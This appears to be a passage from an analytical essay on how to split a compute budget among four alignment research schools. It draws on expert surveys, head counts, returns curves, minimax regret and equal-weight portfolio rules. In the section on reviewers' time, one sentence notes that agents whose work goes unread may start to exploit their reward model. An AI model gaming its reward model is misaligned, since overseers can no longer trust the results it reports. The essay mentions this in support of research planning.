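| School | Area | Raters of importance | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and oversight | Monitoring of language-model agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| | Iterated amplification (a model learns to imitate a person who has AI help) | 9 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 |
| | Recursive reward modelling (AI helps people to judge AI) | 9 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 |
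| | Training on feedback from AI | 10 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying methods | 8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| | Foundations | 8 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| | Analysis of features and circuits | 7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| Formal guarantees | Verifiable and robust architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| | Formal verification | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| Agent foundations | Decision theory and rational agency | 10 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
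| | Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |

Promise varies much more within schools than between them. Training and oversight has both the best and the worst area in the table, and embedded agency scores higher than training on feedback from AI. The average promise of these areas is 12.8 for training and oversight, 13.3 for interpretability, 12.4 for formal guarantees and 11.4 for agent foundations. Adding or dropping one area could change the ranking of the schools.

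Nine of the fifteen areas that the surveyed experts ranked highest belong to none of the four schools. They concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. An allocator who considered only the four schools would give these areas no compute.

Raters also agreed much more about some schools than others, which the averages don't show. The variance in importance ratings was 0.50 for agent monitoring and 2.63 for verifiable architectures. A panel split evenly between 1s and 5s would have a variance of about 4. Agent monitoring leads verifiable architectures by 0.75 points on importance, but with so few raters and so much disagreement, the standard error of that gap is about 0.52, so it could be due to chance. Agreement also varied within interpretability. Raters largely agreed about validating and applying methods but disagreed sharply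 about features and circuits, where the variance on importance was 2.95. That fits the split between the school's pragmatic wing and those who want to reverse-engineer the whole network.

These ratings are also hard to convert to credences, because nobody asked the respondents how likely each approach was to work. The importance ratings assume that the problem has been solved, and the tractability ratings concern the next $10 million, which makes them closer to a returns curve. An allocator who uses promise as a credence and then also applies a returns curve counts tractability twice. Importance alone hardly separates the approaches, with averages ranging from 3.63 for agent foundations to 3.87 for formal guarantees. The tractability ratings also predate research agents like those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made experiments much cheaper without helping theory as much.

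Any survey of this kind has to account for raters favouring their own school. Suppose the 100 raters in the earlier invented example (split 60, 25, 10 and 5 among the four schools) each gave their own school a credence of 60 per cent and split the rest equally among the other three. The average over all raters would be 41 per cent for training and oversight, 25 for interpretability, 18 for formal guarantees and 16 for agent foundations. Averaging within each school first, and then across schools, would give every school 25 per cent, so the training school comes first only because more of its members answered.

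O'Brien and colleagues partly avoided that bias by averaging each area's ratings, so a score doesn't depend on how many people rated the area. But respondents rated only the fields they knew, so enthusiasts may have rated their own areas. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check. They consider it a strong signal for funders that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, but the same result would appear if nearly everyone liked their own work. Still, respondents' favoritism toward their own areas can't have been overwhelming, since the people who chose to rate embedded agency gave it only 3.55 for importance.

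A better survey would ask each respondent which school they belong to, have everyone rate all four, and report outsiders' ratings separately. That needs a larger sample, which seems attainable. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes answers from about 125 alignment researchers, although at the invented proportions only six or so would come from agent foundations. Outsiders' ratings have a weakness too, because outsiders often know a school mainly by its reputation, which tends to favour whatever is already popular.

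### Counting people and money

Head counts avoid the small samples of surveys and show what researchers work on. Arb Research estimates 100 to 200 full-time staff for reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into simple features, each meant to match one concept. It estimates 10 to 100 for guaranteed-safe AI, the main agenda for formal guarantees, and 5 to 10 for proofs that a safety procedure would work with unlimited resources. It gives no figure for agent foundations, but it puts related work on natural abstractions (a theory of which concepts different minds would share) at 1 to 10.

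The next table adds up the midpoints of these ranges. Agent foundations includes the figures for self-modifying agents and the learning-theoretic agenda, and training and oversight is set at 500 people. The table also shows the credences an allocator would assign in proportion to head count, average promise, or the promise of each school's best area. Percentages are rounded.

| School | People | By head count | By average promise | By best area |
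|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and oversight | 500 | 62% | 26% | 32% |
| Interpretability | 225 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Formal guarantees | 63 | 8% | 25% | 21% |
| Agent foundations | 14 | 2% | 23% | 19% |

Agent foundations gets 2 per cent or 23 per cent depending on the source. Neither conversion is very good, because a five-point scale puts all the schools close together and the head counts are very rough.

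Head count also depends on more than a school's prospects. Companies need people who can make a commercial model behave well, and they would employ many of them even if they thought the approach would fail on more powerful systems. Researchers go where there are jobs, supervisors and tools, and they don't leave immediately when results disappoint. The review that gives a figure of 50 to 100 staff for sparse coding also lists *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it was giving the method lower priority. Changes in head count might therefore be more informative than head count itself, especially when experienced people leave a school they know well.

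A credence based on head count would also tend to confirm itself. The largest school would get the most compute, its agents would produce the most papers, and those papers would attract more people, raising its head count the following year. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warn that funders without better guidance will favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, crowding out neglected work.

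Funding is a weak guide to how promising a school is, even though funders study proposals before they pay. Arb Research gives few amounts. It reports over $1 million for emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, but for most agendas it lists only the funders' names. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is listed as a funder of sparse coding, guaranteed-safe AI and the learning-theoretic agenda. A table of grants per agenda would therefore reflect the opinions of a few grant-makers, some of whom decide on several schools at once. It would also leave out most of the training school's budget, which companies spend internally.

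### Checking past predictions

A school that understands AI systems better than its rivals should be better at predicting experiments. For example, all four schools could have estimated in advance the probability that the gains Chen and colleagues found on a small model would carry over to larger ones. The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

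Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Arb Research collected forecasts like these, though Arb Research does track agendas that came to nothing. A track record would also take a long time to build. Suppose the schools forecast events that each happen 70 per cent of the time, and one school always gives 80 per cent while its rival always gives 50. Their expected Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.25, and that gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 resolved questions. Questions on which the schools strongly disagree would show much sooner which one forecasts better, so an organisation that wants a track record should look for those.

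A record of forecasts would favour schools that make claims about present models. The training and interpretability schools could make dozens of checkable forecasts a month. A claim from agent foundations about systems that rewrite themselves may stay unresolved until such systems exist, by which time the allocator will have used most of the compute.

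## Computing the split when the estimates are trusted

Suppose the allocator has settled on a credence for each school, perhaps from a survey of researchers, and takes it at face value. Each school's share of the compute should depend on both its credence and how much more it can do with more compute, so a school with a credence of 25 per cent should not necessarily get 25 per cent of the compute.

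An organisation has 1,000 units of compute. Its allocator thinks training and oversight has a 50 per cent chance of being right, interpretability 25, formal guarantees 15 and agent foundations 10. Exactly one school is right, and the work of the other three is worth nothing. If the right school receives x units, it produces x^ρ of useful output, where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the output takes twice the compute at ρ = 1 and four times the compute at ρ = 0.5.

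### From credences to shares

The allocator wants the split with the highest expected output, which is the sum over schools of credence × share^ρ. One more unit of compute raises that sum by p × ρ × x^(ρ−1) for a school with credence p and share x, and this gain shrinks as x grows. As long as the gain is larger for one school than for another, moving a unit towards the larger gain helps. At the best split the gain is therefore the same everywhere. For two schools with credences p and q and shares x and y,

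p × x^(ρ−1) = q × y^(ρ−1), so x / y = (p / q)^(1/(1−ρ))

Each school's share is proportional to its credence raised to the power 1/(1−ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5. The four squared credences are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.345, so training and oversight gets 0.25/0.345 of the budget, or 725 units.

| ρ | Training and oversight | Interpretability | Formal guarantees | Agent foundations | Output lost by giving the favourite everything |
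|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 500 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 563 | 237 | 125 | 75 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 725 | 181 | 65 | 29 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 967 | 30 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

As ρ rises, agent foundations goes from 100 units of compute to almost none, though its credence stays at 10 per cent. A school with twice its rival's credence gets twice the compute when ρ is near 0, four times as much at 0.5 and 32 times as much at 0.8. To give agent foundations 100 units at ρ = 0.5, the allocator would have to raise the school's credence to about 18 per cent. An organisation that surveys researchers for months but guesses ρ therefore bases about half of the decision on a guess.

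When ρ is near 0, the shares match the credences. John Kelly of Bell Labs described the same rule for gamblers in 1956. A gambler who stakes all his money on race after race, and wants it to grow as fast as possible, should maximise the expected logarithm of his capital. He does this by betting on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds. A power curve with ρ close to 0 ranks the possible splits as a logarithm does. (At exactly 0, output would not depend on compute and every split would tie.) Kelly's gambler, though, spreads his bets because he has to keep some money for the next race, whereas the allocator may bet only once, and spreads because a school's tenth agent adds much less than its first.

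Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, set a similar problem for a ruler who assigns chemists to two methods of finding a molecule's structure. He used a curve that rises towards a ceiling, p × (1 − e^(−kx)), where k measures how quickly a method responds to effort. Applied to the four schools with k = 0.005, it gives 425, 287, 185 and 103 units. This split is flatter than the credences, because the favourite is already near its ceiling. With k = 0.001 the split is 847, 153, 0 and 0. The power curve gives every school some compute, because its slope is infinite at zero and the first small amount always has a very high return. This is a property of the formula, and a real school may need far more than a small amount.

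### Evidence on the returns curve

Growth models of AI research make the pace of progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda). When λ is below 1, parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. λ is the closest published parameter to ρ, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the data identify λ only jointly with other parameters, such as how fast ideas get harder to find.

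He does estimate a combined return of about 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This means that each time cumulative research doubles, the amount of research that a unit of compute can do doubles about 1.07 times. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get roughly 1 more simply, since the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both about tripled each year. They list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and using these in place of the tripling of efficiency gives returns from 0.4 to 2.1.

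If the allocator values efficiency itself, a return of 1 makes four times the research worth four times as much, which justifies setting ρ at 1 and giving the favourite everything. An allocator who values each doubling of efficiency equally would count four times the research as two doublings and eight times as three. That is a logarithmic curve, which puts ρ near 0. Both allocators can cite the same data, and alignment research has no agreed unit of output that would settle which of them is right. The data also describe whole companies adding staff and chips over several years, which is very different from a school adding agents.

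METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured agents more directly by giving them up to $10,000 per run to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Two older models soon stopped finding improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept improving roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget bought a similar gain. They ended about 1.5 and 1 per cent faster, respectively, than the record they started from. People seem to do better with large budgets. Judging from interviews with two prolific contributors, a 1 per cent gain costs very roughly $2,500 in labour, and that cost hardly changed while training time halved. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would buy a 4 per cent gain.

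Ord sees a similar pattern in METR's measurements of the length of task an agent can complete. The curve for people is close to a straight line, while every agent's curve eventually flattens as the agent gets more compute. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, suggests this is because agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare the agent to a robot helping with the apple harvest. Once it has picked everything within reach, a second robot of the same height adds little.

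These curves are fragile because, as METR (2026) warns in a companion note, an agent may choose a different strategy when it expects a larger budget, so a long run stopped early is not the same as a short run. The curves also describe work on a single problem. A school can start a new project when an old one stalls, so its curve should be straighter than that of any one project, provided its agents can find enough different projects. They may not be able to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

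Putting more agents on the same problem helps in some cases but not others. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents scored 21 per cent higher than one on a programming contest problem, but no higher on improving the training of a small chat model. If four agents count as four times the effort, the 21 per cent gain implies a ρ of about 0.14, though a contest score has no natural zero, so a different scale would give a different ρ. *ResearchGym* (2026) let agents launch several experiments at once and got worse results than with one at a time, because the agents spent their time debugging coordination failures.

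Better organisation can raise the curve. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents worked on speeding up code for graphics processors. The code ran 1.9 to 27.5 per cent faster, measured by latency, when the agents shared findings and took specialised roles than when they explored independently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, regards agent teams as a technology for using more compute on one project. If that technology improves, estimates of ρ from early 2026 will be too low.

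A school's output also depends on its experimental compute, because agents that outnumber the available chips have to wait for their experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends running only as many agents as the experimental compute can keep busy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The compute limit matters less in the running example, because one budget covers both the agents and their experiments, so a school can expand them together.

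An organisation cannot expand its human staff the way it can expand its compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that when an organisation spends efficiently, an input's share of total spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest and the staff stays fixed, ρ is about 0.67 before adjusting for any duplication.

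An allocator could therefore defend any value from near 0 to about 0.67, which would give the favourite between 500 and 862 units. The measurements on agents support the lower end, but they come from problems with a numerical score, and nobody has published a returns curve for interpretability or agent foundations. The schools may well have different curves. The allocator would then still equalise the gain from the last unit given to each school, but would have to find the shares numerically.

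### A minimum useful scale

A few units may produce no progress. Kitcher also considered this case, using a curve that climbs slowly until a method has a critical mass of workers. The minimum probably varies a lot between schools. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a training method in half an hour on one graphics processor, but METR notes that the effect of a new pretraining algorithm on a frontier model may not show until someone has spent millions of dollars on training. Theoretical work needs few chips, though its agents may need many attempts.

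Suppose that, at ρ = 0.5, a school produces nothing if its share is below some minimum, and otherwise produces the square root of its share as before. The allocator has to compare every combination of schools, giving each funded school at least the minimum and dividing the rest according to the formula. The table gives the best result for several minimums.

| Minimum | Training and oversight | Interpretability | Formal guarantees | Agent foundations | Expected output |
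|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 725 | 181 | 65 | 29 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 640 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 18.3 |
| 150 | 680 | 170 | 150 | 0 | 18.1 |
| 250 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Over 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |

The formula gives agent foundations 29 units. If the minimum is higher than that but below about 107 units, the allocator should top the school up to the minimum rather than drop it, because the favourite's last hundred units add so little. The answer changes with the returns curve, and at ρ = 0.8 a minimum of 100 is enough to make giving everything to the favourite the best choice.

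### Agendas that need each other

The example assumes that one school is right and the others are useless, but a solution might need two of them. For example, an oversight method may be unsafe to rely on until researchers can use interpretability to check that it worked. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a system that must run two algorithms, 1/total = 1/first + 1/second. The total can't exceed either part, however good the other becomes.

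With that formula and equal returns curves, the best split between the two schools is half each, whichever one researchers believe in more. If interpretability gets only half as much output from the same compute, it should receive the larger share, about 613 units to 387 at ρ = 0.5. This reverses the earlier result, in which the stronger school received more compute. An allocator who believes in such a pair should assign it a single credence and treat it as one school when dividing the budget.

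### Reviewers' time as a second budget

Agents' work is of little use until someone competent has read it, and if it goes unread, nobody will notice when the agents start to exploit their reward model. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two systems that run experiments for engineers, one of which ran more than 150 in three weeks. The paper reports that people moved from running experiments to designing evaluations and deciding when to change direction.

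Going by the rough head counts given earlier (500, 225, 63 and 14 people), this would affect the two smallest schools most. If compute follows the credences, the training school has one unit per person to review and agent foundations has about seven. Suppose one person can keep up with two units (another invented figure). Formal guarantees can then use only 126 of its 150 units, and agent foundations only 28 of its 100. The remaining 96 units go to the two larger schools, and the split becomes 564, 282, 126 and 28. At ρ = 0.5 the limit hardly matters, because agent foundations gets only 29 units without it.

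### The case for backing the favourite

Agents on one agenda can share tools, code and records of what failed, which helped the agents in AReaL-RSI. Dividing them among four schools would end much of that sharing. If concentrating agents on the favourite brings its returns close to linear, hedging adds almost nothing. At ρ = 0.8, the best split raises expected output by 0.7 per cent over backing the favourite alone, and splitting in proportion to credence produces 17 per cent less than the best split.

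Each additional school also needs a fixed amount of expert time. A reward model on TIGER's scale takes up to 500 hours of rating, whether the school receives 700 units or 29. At ρ = 0.5, including agent foundations raises expected output by 1.5 per cent, and including both agent foundations and formal guarantees raises it by 5 per cent. An organisation could drop both schools and use the time saved, up to 1,000 hours, to keep the favourite's reward model up to date, which Ye and Benton found necessary when agents train for a long time.

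A short deadline strengthens the argument further, because a school has to be right and also finish in time. Suppose the chances of finishing, if right, are 90 per cent for training and oversight, 60 for interpretability, 30 for formal guarantees and 10 for agent foundations. Multiplying these by the credences gives 45, 15, 4.5 and 1 per cent. Even at ρ = 0.5, training and oversight then gets 892 units, interpretability 99, formal guarantees 9 and agent foundations less than one. Even if an allocator doubts these chances, it is hard to argue that a theory of agency is as likely to be ready in three years as a better training method.

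Kitcher's model of choosing between two rival theories leads to a similar conclusion. Dividing the scientists pays only if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the credences in the two theories, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its difficulties if it has enough workers. The value of everyone having worked on the true theory from the start is u₁, and the value of settling the dispute with a divided workforce is u₂, which is always smaller. With credences of 75 and 25 per cent and p = 0.5, dividing the workforce would be better only if u₂ were larger than u₁, so it is never better. With credences of 60 and 40 per cent and the same p, dividing is better if u₂ is more than two-fifths of u₁. The more urgently results are needed, the further u₂ falls below u₁.

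The argument depends on the favourite's credence. An equal split among four schools always gives the right school a quarter of the budget, which produces 4^(−ρ) times the output of the whole budget. Backing only the favourite produces the full output if the favourite is right and nothing otherwise. It therefore beats an equal split when the favourite's credence is above 76 per cent at ρ = 0.2, 50 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 33 per cent at ρ = 0.8. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the two choices tie at 15.8 units of expected output, so lowering the favourite's credence from 50 to 49 per cent would make an equal split better than backing only the favourite.

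## Choosing a split when the estimates cannot be trusted

The split of 725, 181, 65 and 29 units is best only if the allocator's credences are about right, and the sources for those credences disagree badly. With ρ at 0.5, credences based on head counts would give training and oversight about 820 units and agent foundations less than one. Credences based on the average promise scores in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues would give training and oversight 264 units and agent foundations 207. At that value of ρ, the formula squares each credence, which magnifies any error.

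A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent can point to thousands of similar days. Under deep uncertainty there is no such record, and nobody can defend one precise probability against another. Alignment seems to be in that position, because no school has yet aligned a system more capable than people. Researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than humans, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and the same techniques may fail on stronger ones. Experiments eventually showed physicists that the aether did not exist, but a developer who trusts an overoptimistic safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the field's research could at any moment be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that people might be unable to tell which. New evidence has not settled the schools' argument, since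 they disagree about how much good test scores prove.

An allocator can still make rough judgements under deep uncertainty. Few researchers would defend a credence of 99 per cent in any of the four schools. The allocator may well be able to say only that the favourite deserves a credence between 25 and 60 per cent.

### Three rules that need no credences

The maximin rule picks the split whose worst outcome is best. In the running example, where exactly one school is right, the worst outcome is that the right school has the least compute. Giving any school less than 250 of the 1,000 units makes that outcome worse, so maximin gives each school 250.

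The economist Charles Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, explains a second rule with an invented disease called x-pox, which kills everyone it infects. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but they don't know which one and have no time for a trial. Taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everybody lives or everybody dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy.

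Under minimax regret, the agency would treat half with each. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the training and oversight school is right, the best choice would have been to give it all 1,000 units, which produces 31.6 units of output at ρ = 0.5. Giving it 250 units produces 15.8, so the regret is 31.6 − 15.8 = 15.8.

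The table compares four ways of dividing the budget at ρ = 0.5. The third uses credences halfway between the allocator's own and 25 per cent each.

| Split | Output if training and oversight is right | If interpretability is right | If formal guarantees is right | If agent foundations is right | Largest regret | Expected output at the allocator's credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.6 | 15.8 |
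| 725 / 181 / 65 / 29 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| 514 / 228 / 146 / 112 | 22.7 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Maximin and minimax regret agree here because the whole budget would produce the same output in any school, provided that school was right. They give different splits when one school's success would be worth more. Suppose there are only two schools, and the first, when it is right, produces twice as much as the second would from the same compute when it is right. Maximin gives the first school 200 units and the second 800, to make up for the second school's lower output. Minimax regret gives them 640 and 360, because giving the stronger school too little compute risks the larger loss. The minimax regret split seems much more sensible.

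Maximin has a worse problem with anything unproven. Manski gives a formula for dividing a population between a familiar treatment, whose benefit W is known, and a new one whose benefit could be anywhere from L to U:

share for the new treatment = (U − W) / (U − L)

Suppose the training school reliably produces 6 points of progress per unit of compute, and a new school might produce anything from 0 to 10. Minimax regret gives the new school 40 per cent of the budget. Maximin gives it nothing, since its worst case is below 6, and would still give it nothing if its best case were 1,000. Minimax regret errs the other way, and would give the new school 99 per cent in that case. A school could raise its share under minimax regret by claiming a higher best case, so someone outside the school has to set the upper bound.

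Manski's formula assumes that benefits grow in proportion to the number of people treated. The benefits of research usually don't grow proportionally, but Manski's *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) shows that minimax regret also divides the population in a large class of problems without proportional benefits.

The third rule, which investors call 1/N, is to put the same amount into each of N assets without estimating anything. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on return for the risk taken, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. They calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method of optimising a portfolio would need about 3,000 months of past returns to beat 1/N, while investors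 typically use 60 or 120.

Optimising goes wrong because small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the portfolio. *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the example of two practically identical assets, each returning 8 per cent a year. The right portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the standard method puts 635 per cent of his wealth into it, financed by betting heavily against the second.

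The finding has held up fairly well. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison on data up to 2023 and found that more strategies beat 1/N than before, but none did so on every dataset and measure. But *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that 1/N looks good only against investors who estimate returns from short recent samples, which often yield implausible expectations. Kritzman and colleagues restated this case in 2025. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially by optimising.

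According to the 2006 draft, optimising tends to win when there are few assets, a long record, and a large true gain available. The allocator meets the first condition, with only four schools, and it cannot give a school a negative amount of compute, so the absurd portfolios in the example can't occur. But it has no record of returns. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N as a benchmark and do not recommend it as a strategy.

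At ρ = 0.5, equal shares produce 15 per cent less than the computed split if the allocator's credences are right, and the computed split produces 15 per cent less than equal shares if all four schools are equally likely to be right. The halfway split loses about 3 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. It therefore looks like the better choice unless the allocator has a strong reason to trust one set of numbers.

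### When equal shares beat the favourite

The earlier comparison of equal shares with backing only the favourite, for four schools, extends to any number N. With a budget B and a credence p in the favourite, equal shares produce (B/N)^ρ whichever school is right, and backing the favourite has an expected output of p × B^ρ. Equal shares are better when

p × B^ρ < (B/N)^ρ, which simplifies to p < N^(−ρ)

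The size of the budget drops out, and the break-even credence falls as N or ρ rises.

| Number of schools | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 71% | 57% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 6 | 70% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 10 | 63% | 32% | 16% | 10% |

To use the formula, the allocator needs to know only whether the credence in the favourite school is above or below the break-even point. The credence in training and oversight is 62 per cent based on head counts and 26 per cent based on the survey's average promise scores. At ρ = 0.2 both figures are below the break-even point, so equal shares are better whichever source is right. At ρ = 0.5 or 0.8 the break-even point lies between them, so the better split depends on which source is right.

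The formula assumes that one of the schools is right. If they may all be wrong, p should be the favourite's share of the total credence in the four schools. For example, an allocator who has 30 per cent credence in the favourite, 30 per cent in the other three combined, and 40 per cent in none of the four being right should set p to 50 per cent. Doubt about the whole field is therefore not a reason to spread compute among the schools.

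The computed split is harder to beat than giving everything to the favourite. If the allocator has overrated the favourite but has the right proportions among the other three, the split of 725, 181, 65 and 29 beats equal shares until the favourite's true credence falls below about 33 per cent. At ρ = 0.5, an allocator whose lowest plausible figure for the favourite is 40 per cent therefore has little reason to choose equal shares.

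### The trouble with counting schools

An equal split depends on how many schools there are, and there is no natural way to count them. Suppose the training and oversight school declares itself two schools, one for training and one for oversight, each with half the original credence and its own returns curve. The table shows how much the two receive in total.

| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
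|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250 | 400 |
| Shares in proportion to credence | 500 | 500 |
| Computed split at ρ = 0.5 | 725 | 568 |

Equal shares reward the school for dividing and cut the other three from 250 units to 200 each. Every school has the same incentive, so there would eventually be dozens of tiny ones. Maximin and minimax regret have the same weakness, since both treat each school on the list as one way the world could be. Leaving compute unspent could also count as an option. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, notes that if doing nothing is as uncertain as the other options, it gets only a 1/N share.

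Fixing the list of schools before announcing the rule stops strategic splitting, but people can still argue about which schools belong on it. The four schools used here leave out evaluation and monitoring, and adding a fifth school for them would take 50 units from each of the others.

The merging test described earlier for reward models is a better safeguard because it would detect schools that differ only in name. But raters who know that funding depends on the test can disagree on purpose, and two groups that like the same papers might still be betting on different approaches.

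The allocator could also divide the budget in stages, first among broad branches and then within each. If a school then splits, only the shares within its own branch change. But the choice of branches matters just as much. If formal guarantees and agent foundations form a single "theory" branch alongside the other two schools, they get 167 units each instead of 250.

Gelmini and Uberti test a partial remedy from finance, the equal risk contribution portfolio, in which each asset adds the same amount to the total risk. With three equally risky assets, two of them identical and the third unrelated, equal shares (1/N) put 67 per cent into the identical pair. Equal risk contribution puts in 59 per cent, and a rule that treated the pair as one asset would put in 50. In their tests, equal risk contribution beat 1/N on return for risk more often than any other strategy did, but it requires an estimate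 of how the assets move together.

Only shares proportional to credence are completely unaffected when a school splits, but they depend on the credences that the allocator didn't trust. Rough credences may be enough. An allocator who can't say whether the training school deserves 40 or 60 per cent can still say that counting its halves as separate schools shouldn't change their total share.

### Worldview diversification

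Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, faced a similar decision about how to divide its grant money. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. He estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a human's, and no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters. His policy was to put significant resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible, though he stresses that the amounts need not be equal.

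He first gives the case against splitting, which is that a donor who wants to do the most good should follow her best guess, because backing the wrong cause is not a disaster for her as bankruptcy is for an investor. His main answer is that returns diminish. He guesses that ten times the money in a field such as farm animal welfare would achieve only about twice as much, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. If one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others, giving it everything is then worth 10 points, while an even split is worth 14. The break-even formula gives the same result, since the favourite has 36 per cent of the total value, below the 50 per cent threshold for ten options at that ρ.

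In another of his arguments, people with different values must agree on a rule before learning which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that whoever gets the money should fund the others' causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By his figures, the rich person gives up at most about half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others gain a great deal. Working in several fields also makes it easier to change priorities later, because a funder that already has staff in a field can expand there quickly.

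Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a 2025 restatement, calls one argument most compelling, that worldviews may have no common scale, so nobody can say neutrally which does more good. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any one standard. It does not claim to have a precise formula.

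For alignment, the older argument is more useful. The schools disagree mostly about what will work, which future systems will presumably settle, whereas no experiment will show how much a chicken's welfare matters. Diminishing returns and the value of keeping options open apply directly. For example, an organisation with no raters or reward model for agent foundations could not quickly expand its work in that school.

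An alignment failure could be permanent, which would make it comparable to the bankruptcy Karnofsky discusses, but that alone is no reason to hedge. If all that matters is whether someone solves the problem, the allocator should maximise the chance of a solution. Suppose the right school needs 400 units to succeed. Equal shares are then certain to fail, while giving 500 units to training and oversight and 500 to interpretability succeeds with probability 75 per cent. A partial solution to alignment may be worth nothing, whereas treating half the population correctly in x-pox saves half the lives.

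An organisation's split should also depend on what others are funding. Suppose other organisations already spend 2,000 units on training and oversight, 800 on interpretability, 150 on formal guarantees and 50 on agent foundations. An allocator who wants the best worst case for the whole field would put all 1,000 units into the two smallest schools, with 450 for formal guarantees and 550 for agent foundations, bringing each up to 600. Some organisations might therefore need to split their own budgets quite unevenly to balance the field. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversifying for a donor who gives even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

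### When schools fail together

So far we have assumed that only one school can be right. In practice, two might both work, or the same surprise might make both fail. If two schools each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 per cent when only one can be right and 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) when their chances are independent. If they succeed or fail together, it is 30 per cent, so the second school adds nothing to the chance of success.

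A school's value to the portfolio can differ a lot from its chance of success. Suppose the favourite has a 50 per cent chance. Adding a school with a 30 per cent chance that can succeed only if the favourite does will not raise the chance of at least one success. Adding a school with a 10 per cent chance, independent of the favourite, raises it by 5 percentage points.

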